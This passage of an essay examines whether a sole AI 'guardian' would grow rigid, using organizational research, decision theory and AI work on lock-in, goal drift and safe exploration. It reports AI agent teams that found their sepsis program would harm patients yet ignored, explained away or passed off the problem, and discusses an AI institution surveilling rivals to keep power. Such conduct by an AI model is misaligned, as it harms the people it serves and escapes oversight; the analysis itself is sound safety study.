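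Competition matters even when no firm goes out of business. Hanson cites evidence that an industry innovates much less when very few firms dominate it. A powerful guardian might also prevent rivals from emerging. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) examine whether institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person) could last for millions of years. They argue that an institution with uncontested military and economic power could keep that power, partly by watching everybody else closely enough to stop them from building a competitor.

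A guardian's makers could still replace it with a successor, as the owners of old software do, but they would have to decide what the successor should be better at. An industry has the advantage of not needing that decision, because badly suited firms lose money and close when conditions change, even if nobody understands what is wrong with them. Makers who choose the candidate that does best against known hazards may select the more rigid one, just as selection favoured the dependable fire services in Hannan and Freeman's argument.

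The lack of rivals may also be less of a loss than it seems. Kunnas's *The Brittle Superintelligence* points out that selection among AI systems would need many trials, a long time, and failures that people survive. If the first failure kills everyone, a population of guardians would have no chance to improve by replacing those that fail. Replacement would help with hazards that do serious but limited damage, but a sole guardian's makers could also learn from that damage and build a better one.

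### When searching stops looking worthwhile

Kunnas also argues that a perfectly rational AI would become rigid even without reviewers or entangled software. Let *C* be the value the AI gives up by exploring, which is constant, and *B*(*u*) the benefit it expects from exploring, where *u* is its uncertainty about the world. The AI explores as long as *B*(*u*) is greater than *C*. As it succeeds, its picture of the world improves, so *u* falls and *B*(*u*) falls with it. If *B*(*u*) is 10*u* and *C* is 1, for example, the AI stops exploring once *u* falls to 0.1. It also gains control over its surroundings, which makes them more predictable, so it starts to see its backup methods as wasteful and drops them. It then has nothing to fall back on when the world changes in a way its picture did not include.

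One objection is that an intelligent system would foresee its own rigidity and keep a permanent budget for exploration. Kunnas's reply depends on the premise that nobody can estimate the value of searching outside the concepts they already have. A physicist who knew only Newton's mechanics could not have calculated the value of discovering quantum mechanics. An AI can estimate what it will gain by testing variations on known methods, though that gain shrinks as it learns. It has no estimate for a search that might reveal a new kind of thing, so it always chooses a guaranteed gain over such a search.

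The premise is plausible for any particular discovery. But having no estimate of a value is different from estimating it at zero, and Kunnas's AI treats them as the same. The physicist could have noticed that people had sometimes gained enormously by questioning accepted ideas, and so set aside some time for it. How well such a record supports an estimate of the chance of an unseen hazard is a question for decision theory.

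Kunnas's own numbers do not support the conclusion either. Kunnas imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, a stock example in AI safety. It can use known methods to make 10⁵⁰ paperclips for certain, or search for something unknown, with a 0.01% chance of making 10¹⁰⁰. Kunnas writes that the certain option wins "under any reasonable discounting". But 0.01% of 10¹⁰⁰ is 10⁹⁶, so the search yields 10⁴⁶ times as many paperclips on average, and an AI that maximized expected paperclips would search. If the AI discounted the future by 1% a year, the certain option would win only if the paperclips from the search were more than 10,000 years away.

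A further claim is that such an AI could never choose to make exploration permanent. In Kunnas's example, reserving 10% of its resources for exploration would lower expected production by 0.1%, and a perfect maximizer cannot do anything that lowers the quantity it maximizes. But the 0.1% loss is an assumption. If permanent exploration raises expected production in the long run, a maximizer has to adopt it. Kunnas accepts this possibility but says the AI would cut exploration as soon as it stopped raising expected production. That would be harmful only if the AI judged exploration by recent results. A shipping company keeps its lifeboats after a year without a sinking because it judges them by how useful they would be in one. Whether a maximizer keeps exploring therefore depends on whether it can estimate, even roughly, the value of searching outside its present concepts.

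An AI's makers could require exploration from the start, for example by basing a tenth of its score on its capacity to explore. Kunnas answers that the AI would then settle on a fixed way of earning that tenth. This is a smaller problem than the original one, since the AI would still be exploring. It could be serious if easy variations counted as exploration, as with a fire service that met its target for new methods by testing forty kinds of hose nozzle.

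Kunnas says what would count against the theory. Under the theory, language models that developers fine-tune heavily on a narrow task should come to use fewer distinct strategies and do worse on problems that need a rare one, even as their ordinary scores improve. If the models keep or improve their ability to solve those problems, the theory does not apply to them. Yue and colleagues found roughly the predicted narrowing after short reinforcement learning, but longer or better-structured training has sometimes added new strategies. Evidently, the narrowing occurs but can be avoided in some cases, which is hard to reconcile with Kunnas's description of it as inevitable.

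The historical evidence in *The Brittle Superintelligence* is weaker still. One of its main examples is Kodak, which Kunnas describes as systematically withdrawing from digital technology, but Vinokurova's research in the company's documents found that Kodak invested heavily in it. People remember several of the other examples, such as Nokia, the Irish potato famine and the 2008 financial crisis, because they ended in collapse.

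### Fixed goals and new methods

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues argue the opposite, that an AI-based institution could keep the same goals for millions of years and still pursue them competently. They think it could store its goals in minds able to judge new situations, keep exact copies in many places, and use error correction to repair damage. They accept that the AI would have to keep learning facts and adjusting its methods. It concerns them that this learning might gradually change its goals, but they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate such drift if it wanted to.

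If they are right, a guardian could keep the fixed goals its makers may want while its methods and beliefs change, so a stable guardian need not be rigid. But they set out to show only that an institution could survive and remain loyal, and a guardian must also protect people. They point out, for example, that a well-prepared AI civilization could survive years of darkness after a disaster because it could have energy sources that do not depend on the sun. People cannot restore themselves from backups, and an institution that outlived them would have failed as their guardian.

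An AI would also lack some of the motives that make human organizations resist change. Finnveden and colleagues note that most people want status and survival as well as their employer's success, whereas designers might be able to build AI systems that care almost entirely about the intended goal. Such a system would have no career to protect in a reorganization, and it could retrain for new work without regretting the years spent learning the old.

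That deals with only some of the obstacles that Hannan and Freeman listed in 1977. Internal politics might disappear, and a guardian able to read every report would not depend on what its subordinates chose to pass on. Sunk costs would partly remain, because software is easy to replace but sensors, laboratories and vaccine factories are not. The obstacles outside the organization would hardly change. Laws would still limit what a guardian could do, and people who had accepted it as a defence against cyberattacks might object if it started inspecting farms.

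### Speed on both sides

Structural inertia is relative to how fast the environment changes, so an organization that reorganizes faster is less inert unless its environment speeds up too. AI may also speed up the hazards a guardian faces. Finnveden and colleagues expect AI that thinks much faster than people to accelerate technological progress and the social processes behind wars and shifts of power, so that a single year could bring a great deal of turmoil. If the guardian and its hazards both became a hundred times faster, the guardian would be as inert as before.

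Structural inertia could even increase, because some parts of a reorganization would not speed up. Suppose a human institution needs twelve months to design a new defence, six to get it approved and six to build it, and a new kind of hazard appears every ten years. Reorganizing then takes two years, a fifth of the time between hazards. Now suppose AI makes both the design work and the arrival of hazards a hundred times faster. The design takes less than four days, but approval and construction still take a year, and a new kind of hazard appears about every five weeks. Reorganizing now takes about ten times as long as the gap between hazards.

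These numbers probably exaggerate the problem, since AI could speed up construction and perhaps approval. A guardian could also slow the hazards by restraining dangerous technologies, as Goertzel's system would. Finnveden and colleagues describe an extreme version in which an institution halts all technological and social progress to avoid dilemmas its founders had not considered. They grant that this could limit its survival in other ways, for instance by preventing it from leaving Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. A guardian that stopped progress would likewise be unable to counter any natural hazard that could only be stopped with technology not yet invented.

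### Restored copies and new recruits

Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequently restoring some of an institution's AI systems to an earlier, well-tested state to keep the institution's goals from drifting. Like the staff turnover that kept March's simulated organizations from decaying, this replaces experienced members with others, but its effect on beliefs is close to the opposite.

The newcomers in March's model helped because some of their random beliefs happened to be right. Restored copies of a guardian all hold the same old beliefs, so restoring a hundred adds no more variety than restoring one. Those beliefs also go out of date, just as March's manual did.

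Finnveden and colleagues also propose taking a majority vote among many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds, to filter out effectively random changes in values. This works when the systems' errors are independent. For example, if each of 51 systems has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 93% of the time. But if all 51 share a mistaken belief, the vote will reproduce it. A vote could therefore protect a guardian from a few copies whose goals had drifted, yet do nothing about a hazard its designers had never considered.

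Restored copies could still help in another way, because people can tell them new facts. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving several copies different summaries of a situation and letting them discuss it. These copies would know about the new hazard without having spent years practising on old ones, much like the people in Luchins's experiment who had not done the practice puzzles and easily found the short solution. But if whoever writes the summaries does not think to ask what is in the warehouse, the copies will not know either.

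Supervision raises a similar problem. Finnveden and colleagues give an example in which researchers who think about a problem for a long time must get every new design approved by copies of themselves that have thought about it much less. This might stop a researcher whose goals had changed, but it could also stop one who had understood something unfamiliar. Finnveden and colleagues note that a good decision can easily sound terrible in a short summary, so the supervisors would need a very high bar for rejecting a design.

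They also say that an institution sufficiently afraid of drift could identify any information that repeatedly made its systems disagree and avoid it from then on. This policy would protect a guardian's goals by making its beliefs rigid, which would be dangerous because evidence of a new hazard might well cause that kind of disagreement.

Finnveden and colleagues do not recommend using all of these measures. They say that constantly restoring every system is incompatible with acting competently, and they suggest limiting frequent resets to work that needs little accumulated knowledge. Detecting an unfamiliar hazard probably needs more, because someone has to remember many small oddities to notice that they form a pattern.

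### Nine agents and a sepsis detector

A guardian would probably consist of many agents that divide up the work. Their lack of careers and office politics might then help less than expected, because some faults of human organizations come from the division of work itself.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with AI teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both, because the budget allowed the program to treat only 14 of the 100 test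 patients, and 28 had sepsis.

Teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. More capable models did not reliably have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

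Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to read the agents' records. They found that agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Some of the agents that found the problem ignored it, some explained it away, and some treated it as another agent's responsibility. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage in the sepsis task shrank from about 24 points to about 4 when the researchers accounted for these behaviours. The evidence was weaker in the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

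These agents stayed within their assignments because developers train models to follow instructions closely, which is usually what people want. The agents had no careers to protect. The result resembles the CIA's failure to put Khalid al-Mihdhar on the list of people to refuse entry, when an employee did not think even the bin Laden unit was responsible for doing so.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models in the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, was more effective. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by about 26 points compared with an ordinary team. The gain was about 32 points when the manager also wrote a document of safety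 requirements.

The study is indirect evidence about novel hazards, because it used only Anthropic's models and tested a danger that the agents' instructions described. But a novel hazard would seem to make the problem worse. The sepsis teams left the checking to each other even though they knew that missed cases were fatal. A guardian's makers can assign every known hazard to one of its agents, but not a hazard they have not thought of.

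## Decision theory: what foresight does and does not correct

Most of the learners in the simulations were short-sighted, and a guardian that planned far ahead would avoid only some of their mistakes. Decision theorists have worked out that even a perfect planner in the same position would fall into some of the traps.

### The value of finding out

In a bandit problem, a planner has to decide how much a piece of information is worth. The statistician John Gittins found a rule for this in the 1970s. It gives every option a number, now called the Gittins index, and the planner always picks the option with the highest index. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) explains that this is the best strategy if the choices go on indefinitely and the planner discounts the future at a constant rate, so that a result at the next fire is worth a fixed fraction γ of the same result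 today.

*The Gittins Index* (2025) describes the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent guaranteed one. Suppose a new foam either always works or never works, with equal chances, and a single use shows which. A use scores 1 if the foam works and 0 if it doesn't. The expected score is 0.5, but the fire service should prefer trying the foam even to an old procedure that always scores 0.8, because it can keep using the foam if it works and go back to the old procedure if it fails. With γ at 0.9, trying the foam is as good as a procedure that always scores 0.91, so the foam's index is 0.91. The extra 0.41 is a bonus for learning from the first use whether the foam works.

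The index is the highest value the planner can get for the following ratio by choosing when to stop using the option:

(expected discounted reward before stopping) / (expected discounted time before stopping)

The best plan for the foam is to stop if the first use fails and otherwise to keep using it indefinitely. An endless run of successes is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, so the expected reward is half of that, or 5. The expected discounted time is half of 10 plus half of 1, or 5.5, so the index is 5/5.5, or 0.91. A less patient planner gains less from the information, and the index falls to 0.67 when γ is 0.5.

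The rule also covers options that improve with practice. *Tabular and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Gittins Index* (2024) describes a setting in which each use of an option can move it to a new state with a different reward. In the earlier example, procedure A scored 54 and the less practised procedure B scored 40. With γ at 0.9, A's index is 56.8 and B's is 68.4, so the planner switches to B at once. It would stay with A only if γ were below about 0.78. A guardian that knew practice would improve its results, and gave reasonable weight to the future, would therefore avoid the simplest competency trap.

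The rule works only if options do not change while unused and using one does not affect the others. Turbulence breaks the first condition, and the interlocking parts of a racing car break the second. According to *The Gittins Index*, the mathematician Tor Lattimore has called the Gittins setting the "miraculous case" because the best strategy is too hard to compute in more general settings. A real guardian would therefore have to approximate that strategy.

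### Slow starters

The planner that switched to B knew that B would improve. In *Revisiting the competency trap*, Denrell and Le Mens (2020) studied learners that have to discover for themselves how an option will change. In the simulations, which Jerker Denrell describes in an article for Warwick Business School, an option could start well and either stay good or decline, or start badly and either improve or stay bad.

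The learners considered the long term and explored a good deal. Among options of equal expected value, they still came to prefer those that started well and declined, rather than those that started badly and improved. Even a rational learner with foresight that balanced exploration and exploitation optimally had this preference.

For example, suppose a fire service expects twenty chemical fires, and its standard procedure scores 50 at each. It is considering a new procedure, which is equally likely to be any of the four kinds. Any change in the new procedure's score comes after its tenth use.

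| New procedure | Score, uses 1–10 | Score, uses 11–20 | Times a perfect planner uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always good | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Declines | 80 | 20 | 11 |
| Improves | 20 | 80 | 1 |
| Always bad | 20 | 20 | 1 |

If the first use scores 80, the planner continues and learns at the eleventh use whether the procedure has declined. If the first use scores 20, the planner knows there is a 50% chance that the procedure will improve later. Finding out would mean losing 30 points at each of the next nine fires, or 270 in all. If the procedure then improved, the planner would gain 300 points over the last ten fires. If it didn't, the planner would lose another 30 points before giving up. Persisting loses 135 points on average, so the planner stops after the first use.

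Over twenty uses, the declining procedure and the improving one would have the same average score. After the first use, the planner expects a late score of 50 from either, which is 30 too high for the declining procedure and 30 too low for the improving one. The planner keeps using the declining procedure, so it corrects the overestimate, but it never corrects the underestimate. Denrell and Le Mens attribute the bias to this asymmetry in correcting errors, and conclude that even optimally designed selection systems will be biased against late bloomers.

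A longer future weakens the effect. In the example, persisting with a slow starter is worthwhile on average if more than nineteen fires will follow the tenth use. If only one slow starter in ten improved, more than ninety-nine fires would have to follow. Foresight therefore helps most against a hazard that recurs often. If a type of hazard appears once a decade, a guardian may never reach the tenth use.

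In the Warwick article, Denrell argues that staying in the trap is the rational choice and that no firm should try to avoid it. He notes that after Sony produced an electronic camera in 1981, Kodak studied the likely spread of digital cameras and concluded that it had ten years to prepare. That estimate proved fairly accurate, but Kodak may still have lacked enough evidence to justify investing more. Denrell adds that people remember Kodak but not the firms that may have ruined themselves by investing in digital cameras too early.

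His advice makes sense for a firm that cares about its own returns. An economy also contains entrepreneurs with an irrational faith in their products, and a few of them persist long enough to discover they were right. Other people benefit from the discovery, even though most such entrepreneurs lose money. A sole guardian would have no irrational competitors to learn from. It could persist with unpromising defences itself, but most of them would stay bad, and it would have fewer resources for the hazards it already knew how to stop.

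### One bad result

Learners can underrate an option even if it doesn't improve with practice. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls a more general form of the problem the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and would never sit on one again, even a cold one. A learner that avoids whatever has gone badly gets no more information about it. Denrell and March used this to explain resistance to change, which people usually attribute to character traits such as a dislike of uncertainty.

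Suppose the fire service's usual procedure scores 0.6 at every fire. A new foam scores 1 when it works, and the service treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a perfect planner tries the foam first. If the foam fails, the planner's estimate of its success rate drops to one third. The usual procedure now looks better, even counting the value of learning more about the foam, so the planner never uses the foam again. If the foam's true success rate is 80%, at least one perfect planner in five will abandon it for good. A planner whose first use succeeds keeps using the foam, so if the true rate is 40%, it eventually learns that the foam is worse than the usual procedure.

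De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, studied the same kind of choice with a traveller who can take a short path through grass, which may hide a snake, or a long safe detour. The detour reveals nothing about snakes, so once an optimal traveller prefers it, they learn nothing that would change their mind. A few unlucky walks can therefore lead to a lifetime of detours even when the short path is better.

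More patience makes this mistake less likely. But as Francetich and Kreps (2023) point out in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, a strategy that is optimal when future rewards are discounted can settle on an inferior option, and its losses compared with the best option then grow without limit. They also found that two popular machine-learning strategies that usually keep such losses low can do badly when future rewards are discounted. The makers of a guardian would have to choose between maximizing discounted rewards and keeping long-run losses low. If they made it discount the future heavily, it would stop learning sooner.

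Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the effect occurs even when the learner only looks less often at options that seem less promising, without avoiding them completely. His examples concern payoffs, but the same mathematics applies to a guardian that studies a threat more closely when it looks more dangerous.

Suppose the guardian takes two readings of how dangerous something is. If their average is above the true value, it takes ten more readings, and if it is below, only one more. On average, an initial error of +1 shrinks to 2/12, or about 0.17, while an initial error of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. The two errors are equally likely, so the guardian will tend to underestimate the danger. If the readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the final estimate is 0.14 too low on average, and about 59% of final estimates are below the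 true value. With readings five times as noisy, the average error is five times as large.

Something like this may have happened in British pandemic planning. Officials expected few deaths from a new non-flu disease, so they had little reason to study such diseases further.

A learner can partly correct for this by giving small samples less weight. Denrell shows that if many learners update their beliefs correctly by Bayes' rule, which takes sample size into account, their average belief is unbiased. But if the payoffs and the learners' initial expectations both follow bell curves, more than half of the learners still end up with a belief below the average, balanced by a few larger errors in the other direction. A sole guardian would have only its own belief. Adding a correction would not improve that belief, because it would already be the best one the evidence allowed. The guardian would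 need more evidence about the threats it had been neglecting.

None of this depends on human psychology. Denrell's co-author Gaël Le Mens also studies how AI systems learn from information that their own past decisions have shaped, according to his Barcelona School of Economics page.

An organization can partly correct for noisy results with fairly little effort. *Cautious Exploitation* recommends that it change its beliefs slowly while nearly always choosing the option it rates highest. Suppose the fire service rates its current procedure at 0.7 and the next best at 0.6, and then has a failure, which scores 0. If the service gives the latest result half the weight, the current procedure's rating drops to 0.35 and the service switches. If it gives that result a tenth of the weight, the rating drops only to 0.63 and the service keeps the procedure until more failures follow.

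This worked well in simulations where one result was weak evidence of an option's quality. It worked less well where a single trial was enough to judge an option, as when Thomas Edison tested filaments for the light bulb, because the learner would stop at the first satisfactory option unless it also had a deliberate policy of exploring. A guardian facing a novel hazard would presumably have both difficulties, because it would have to find a defence among many candidates and judge it from very few incidents.

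A wrong belief about practice can be equally persistent. Zhu and Zhao, in *A Rational Model of Growth Mindset Theory*, simulated agents that divide their time between practising a skill, which earns nothing immediately, and using it. In one setting, an agent has 45 steps and can use an easy skill, which earns 68 points a step plus 5 for each level gained, or a harder one, which earns 34 points plus 10 for each level. Each step of practice raises the skill by one level with probability *m*.

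An agent that believes *m* is 0.3 calculates that it should use the easy skill throughout, for 3,060 points. If *m* is really 0.7, practising the harder skill for twenty steps would have raised its expected total to about 4,350, but the agent never practises, so it never learns this. An agent that wrongly believes *m* is 0.7 does practise, sees how often it fails, and corrects its estimate. These agents plan as if their current estimate were certain, so they ignore what they could learn from a few steps of practice. A planner that properly valued this information would practise somewhat more, so foresight could weaken this trap, at least when enough steps remain.

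### Incidents of a new type

Unlike a planner in a bandit problem, someone searching outside the concepts they already have doesn't know what the options are. Kunnas argued that nobody can estimate the value of such a search. But part of this estimate is possible, because statisticians can estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a type nobody has recorded.

The method comes from Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a fire service has recorded 40 chemical incidents, and 6 of them were the only one of their type, the Good–Turing estimate is 6/40, or 15%.

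This is reasonable because 6 of the 40 incidents in the record are of a type that none of the other 39 share. If the next incident comes from the same source as the others, it should be of a new type about 6 times in 40.

The estimate is better than assuming that nothing new will happen, an assumption that *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) warns may be a bad idea. But with only 40 incidents, the estimate is rough. If two of the six had happened to match common types, it would be 10%. It also depends on how the service sorts its incidents, and would be 100% if every incident had its own category and zero if all were filed under "chemical".

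The usual analysis also assumes that the incidents are independent draws from one distribution. Under that assumption, according to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's bias is inversely proportional to the number of observations. In a changing world, a longer record includes more incidents from conditions that no longer apply, while a short recent one contains few incidents. A guardian's record would also lack the incidents the guardian had prevented, and no record can include a hazard that killed everyone who could have recorded it.

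The estimate is also weak on very rare types. A type that makes up one incident in a thousand has a 96% chance of not appearing among 40 incidents. If every type in the record had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero, even if many rare types had yet to appear. The 2014 article on urn schemes cites a proof that, without some assumption about the distribution, no estimator is guaranteed to estimate the chance of something new with a small percentage error, however long the record grows.

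An intelligent opponent may choose a method of attack precisely because the guardian has never seen it. The next attack may then be almost certain to be new, so the past frequency of new types is a poor guide to it. The estimate is more useful for natural diseases and industrial accidents, which nobody plans.

Even a perfect estimate of the probability of a new type of incident would not settle which equipment to buy, because the choice also depends on how much harm the new type might do, which can't be estimated from the record. Suppose a fire service can buy either specialized equipment, which saves ten lives at any incident of a known type and none at a new one, or general equipment, which saves eight at both. With a 15% chance of a new type, the specialized equipment saves an average of 8.5 lives per incident and the general equipment saves 8. But if new types endanger three times as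 many people, and the general equipment saves 24 of them, its average rises to 10.4.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have worked out how a rational agent could make choices while knowing that its concepts are incomplete. In their theory, when an agent discovers a new possibility, it reduces its other probabilities in proportion. A fire service that expects 80% of fires to be house fires and 20% to be chemical fires, and then learns about battery fires and gives them 10%, lowers the first two to 72% and 18%, which keeps their ratio at four to one.

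They later extended the theory to agents that expect such discoveries. Such an agent includes "something I cannot yet describe" among the possible outcomes, assigns it a probability and a value, and otherwise chooses much as usual. This is a good answer to the claim that a rational agent must treat the unknown as worthless. But the probability and the value are the agent's own, inferred from its choices, and the theory gives no rule for what they should be. A guardian could satisfy every condition of the theory and still give the unknown far too little weight.

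### Trying everything

In the examples so far, a failed trial does limited damage, so learning more has seemed to require only more patience and a wider search. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning similarly assumes that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops this assumption. In its setting, an agent acts, observes the result and receives a reward between 0 and 1, and this cycle repeats forever. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best still available from wherever it has ended up. This standard is modest in one respect, because an agent stuck at the bottom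 of a pit meets it if no action would help.

They proved that, under one assumption about the real environment, an agent that meets this standard will with probability 1 make any given event, including its own destruction, either happen or become inaccessible. They also proved a slightly weaker version for agents that approach the best available reward only on average over time.

The proof begins by showing that an agent that is optimal in *every* environment must keep trying everything, however bad the results have been. Suppose an agent has mixed two chemicals five times, with poor results, and never does so again. There is a possible environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the sixth mixing and then gives the maximum reward for ever, which Cohen and colleagues call "heaven". Because the agent stops at five, it sees and does the same things in both environments. It therefore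 never reaches heaven in the second environment, so it is not optimal there.

If each attempt at an action has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 1%, this bound is about 37% after 100 attempts and less than 1% after 500. It approaches zero as the number of attempts grows without limit.

The assumption about the real environment is that it contains no "heaven", meaning a course of action that brings nearly maximum reward forever. An agent that found one could reasonably stop exploring. The assumption seems safe, and Cohen and colleagues say that the known asymptotically optimal agents would be destroyed or incapacitated even without it.

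Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They think this would mean a huge loss of ability for any advanced agent in the real world. But under their formal definition, destruction also becomes inaccessible if the agent's most dangerous available action keeps getting safer, with the risk falling towards zero. An agent that steadily improved its protection might therefore count as incapacitated without losing much ability, provided it survived its early experiments.

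More worryingly for a guardian, the theorem holds for any event, including the guardian killing the people it protects. A guardian that really did try everything would eventually kill them unless it first became unable to.

The obvious solution is to give up on being optimal in every environment. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He thought it unlikely to work and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not rule it out and might be missing something wonderful. Most people would say he was right not to try.

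A perfect planner makes the same sort of choice. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and acts optimally given its beliefs, may at some point stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a much simpler agent whose discount factor is 0.9. One button always pays 0.5. Another pays 0 until some unknown moment and 1 forever after, but there is a 50% chance that this moment never comes.

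At the first step, the second button gives a reward of 1 with probability 25%. Trying it once and returning to the first button if it fails is worth 0.5875 per step, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent has to explore early on. But if it presses the second button at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that the button will never give one rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops pressing the button and will never find out if it starts giving rewards at step 1,000.

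Here a planner with perfect foresight settles permanently into a routine, for good reasons, and misses a change in its world. This is an unusually pure case of the rigidity people worry about in a guardian, because it involves no habit, office politics or faulty reasoning. A small, fixed rate of random exploration would eventually find the second button, but it would be a poor way to find a danger that appears only briefly. If a hazard were visible on only one day in a decade, an agent that looked around on one randomly chosen day in a hundred would have a 1% chance of looking on that day.

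### Exploring in models

If some experiments could kill everyone, a guardian has to learn about them without carrying them out. In a simulation, it can cause a disaster, see what happened and start again, even if the same mistake would be irreversible in the real world. A simulated car can leave the road thousands of times. Cohen and colleagues list simulated exploration among the approaches that researchers have proposed, and give driving as an example.

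They also list ways to explore safely in the real world. An agent can limit itself to actions from which it can probably return. It can also ask for help. They designed an agent called Mentee that lets a trusted mentor explore for it, and that hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. They proved that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the chance that it hands over control falls to zero. In a simple test with a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and several asymptotically optimal agents.

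Mentee's safety depends on the mentor never trying anything fatal. Cohen and colleagues suggest that in complex environments a mentor might avoid some very dangerous courses of action because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without recognizing the danger. That would keep Mentee alive but leave both Mentee and the mentor ignorant of the hazards nobody had thought of.

Simulation has a related limit. It can reveal surprising combinations of things its builders understood, such as a power cut that disables the pumps during a flood, but not a process they left out. If the programmers of a simulated warehouse fire left out the reaction between sodium and water, a guardian could fight that fire with water a million times and become steadily more confident in the method. To find the mistake, somebody would have to drop a very small piece of real sodium into water behind a thick screen.

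## Designs that could keep a guardian able to change

To try to keep a guardian able to change, its makers could have it routinely run small real-world tests, like the one with sodium. They could also try at least four other designs. Each design addresses a different cause of rigidity and has drawbacks even in years when nothing goes wrong.

### Disasters that almost happened

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz asked how organizations can learn about events they rarely or never experience. They proposed studying near misses and hypothetical histories, which are events that could have happened but did not. These methods would replace some of the evidence a guardian loses when it succeeds.

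Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Understanding “almost”*, found that people think something almost happened when a small change to its cause would have brought it about. By that standard, a warehouse fire is a near miss if it burns out a metre from a store of sodium, but not if the warehouse has never held sodium.

Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters. Suppose a town has 40 warehouse fires a year, and a fire becomes a disaster only if the alarm and the sprinklers both fail. Each fails in 5% of fires, independently of the other. In ten years, the town will have on average one disaster and about 38 fires in which exactly one of the two fails. The fire service can use those 38 fires to estimate both failure rates long before it has seen enough disasters to learn from.

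A falling number of near misses can mean that the safeguards have improved, but it can also mean that they have started to fail together. If the alarm and the sprinklers share a power supply and always fail together, the town will have two disasters a year and no near misses.

Even a clear near miss can support opposite lessons. March and his colleagues pointed out that when a pilot avoids a collision, the event is evidence of danger and also evidence that pilots can handle it. A guardian that recorded every averted catastrophe as a success would learn only that it can handle danger.

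A recent example of rehearsal comes from companies that make DNA to order and screen the orders for dangerous sequences. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether this screening was keeping up with advances in AI. They found a blind spot without anyone having to suffer an attack, then developed and deployed patches that greatly improved detection.

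The blind spot was in an existing defence against a kind of misuse that people already feared. In a reaction published by the Science Media Centre, one expert welcomed the early discovery but called predicting future proteins of concern a significant challenge. Rehearsal seems best at finding hazards similar to known ones, which would still be very useful to a guardian.

Rehearsal also needs someone who will act on the results. The DNA researchers' team included people who could change the screening software, but Britain's health department never assigned the twelve actions that came out of its rehearsal of a coronavirus outbreak. Rehearsal also takes staff time, and a list of the weaknesses it finds could reach an attacker. A guardian that wrote all its own scripts would rehearse only what it could already anticipate, so its makers would do better to have outsiders write some.

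### A crew that never goes to house fires

Rehearsals usually give way to ordinary work because ordinary work produces results sooner. One solution is to assign exploration to people who have no ordinary work. *The Ambidextrous Organization* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2004) describes companies that did well at both their existing business and new ones. These companies kept exploratory units separate, with their own processes, structures and cultures, but tied them to the rest of the firm through a close-knit senior team.

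Management researchers call the ability to both explore and exploit *ambidexterity*. Hill, in *Organizational Ambidexterity*, contrasts this structural version with a "contextual" one, in which the same unit does both. A fire service using the contextual version would ask every crew to fit visits to the chemical works around its hose drill. One using the structural version would have a dozen people who never went to house fires and whose chief did not judge them by response times.

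A guardian's makers could build its exploratory unit from models with much less training on known hazards than the main body has, which a firm cannot do with its own exploratory unit. These models would be like the people in Luchins's experiment who had not done the practice puzzles. The makers would still have to limit what the unit could try in the real world, since an agent that tried everything would eventually try something fatal.

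Getting the main body to use what the unit finds is harder. Polaroid's engineers had a working digital camera four years before the company sold one. Binns and Tushman stress that an exploratory unit, unlike a spin-out, keeps "targeted integration" with the core business, so that it can draw on the firm's assets and grow within the firm if it succeeds. With too much contact, though, the unit may pick up the main body's habits.

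Suppose an exploratory unit sends a guardian 50 warnings a year, two of them real. Checking a warning costs $1 million, and missing a real hazard costs $100 million. The guardian should check them all, spending $50 million to avoid $200 million in losses. But 48 of the 50 checks will find nothing, and if the main body's score counts only known threats stopped, every check will lower it. The main body would need either a duty to answer each warning or credit in its score for checking.

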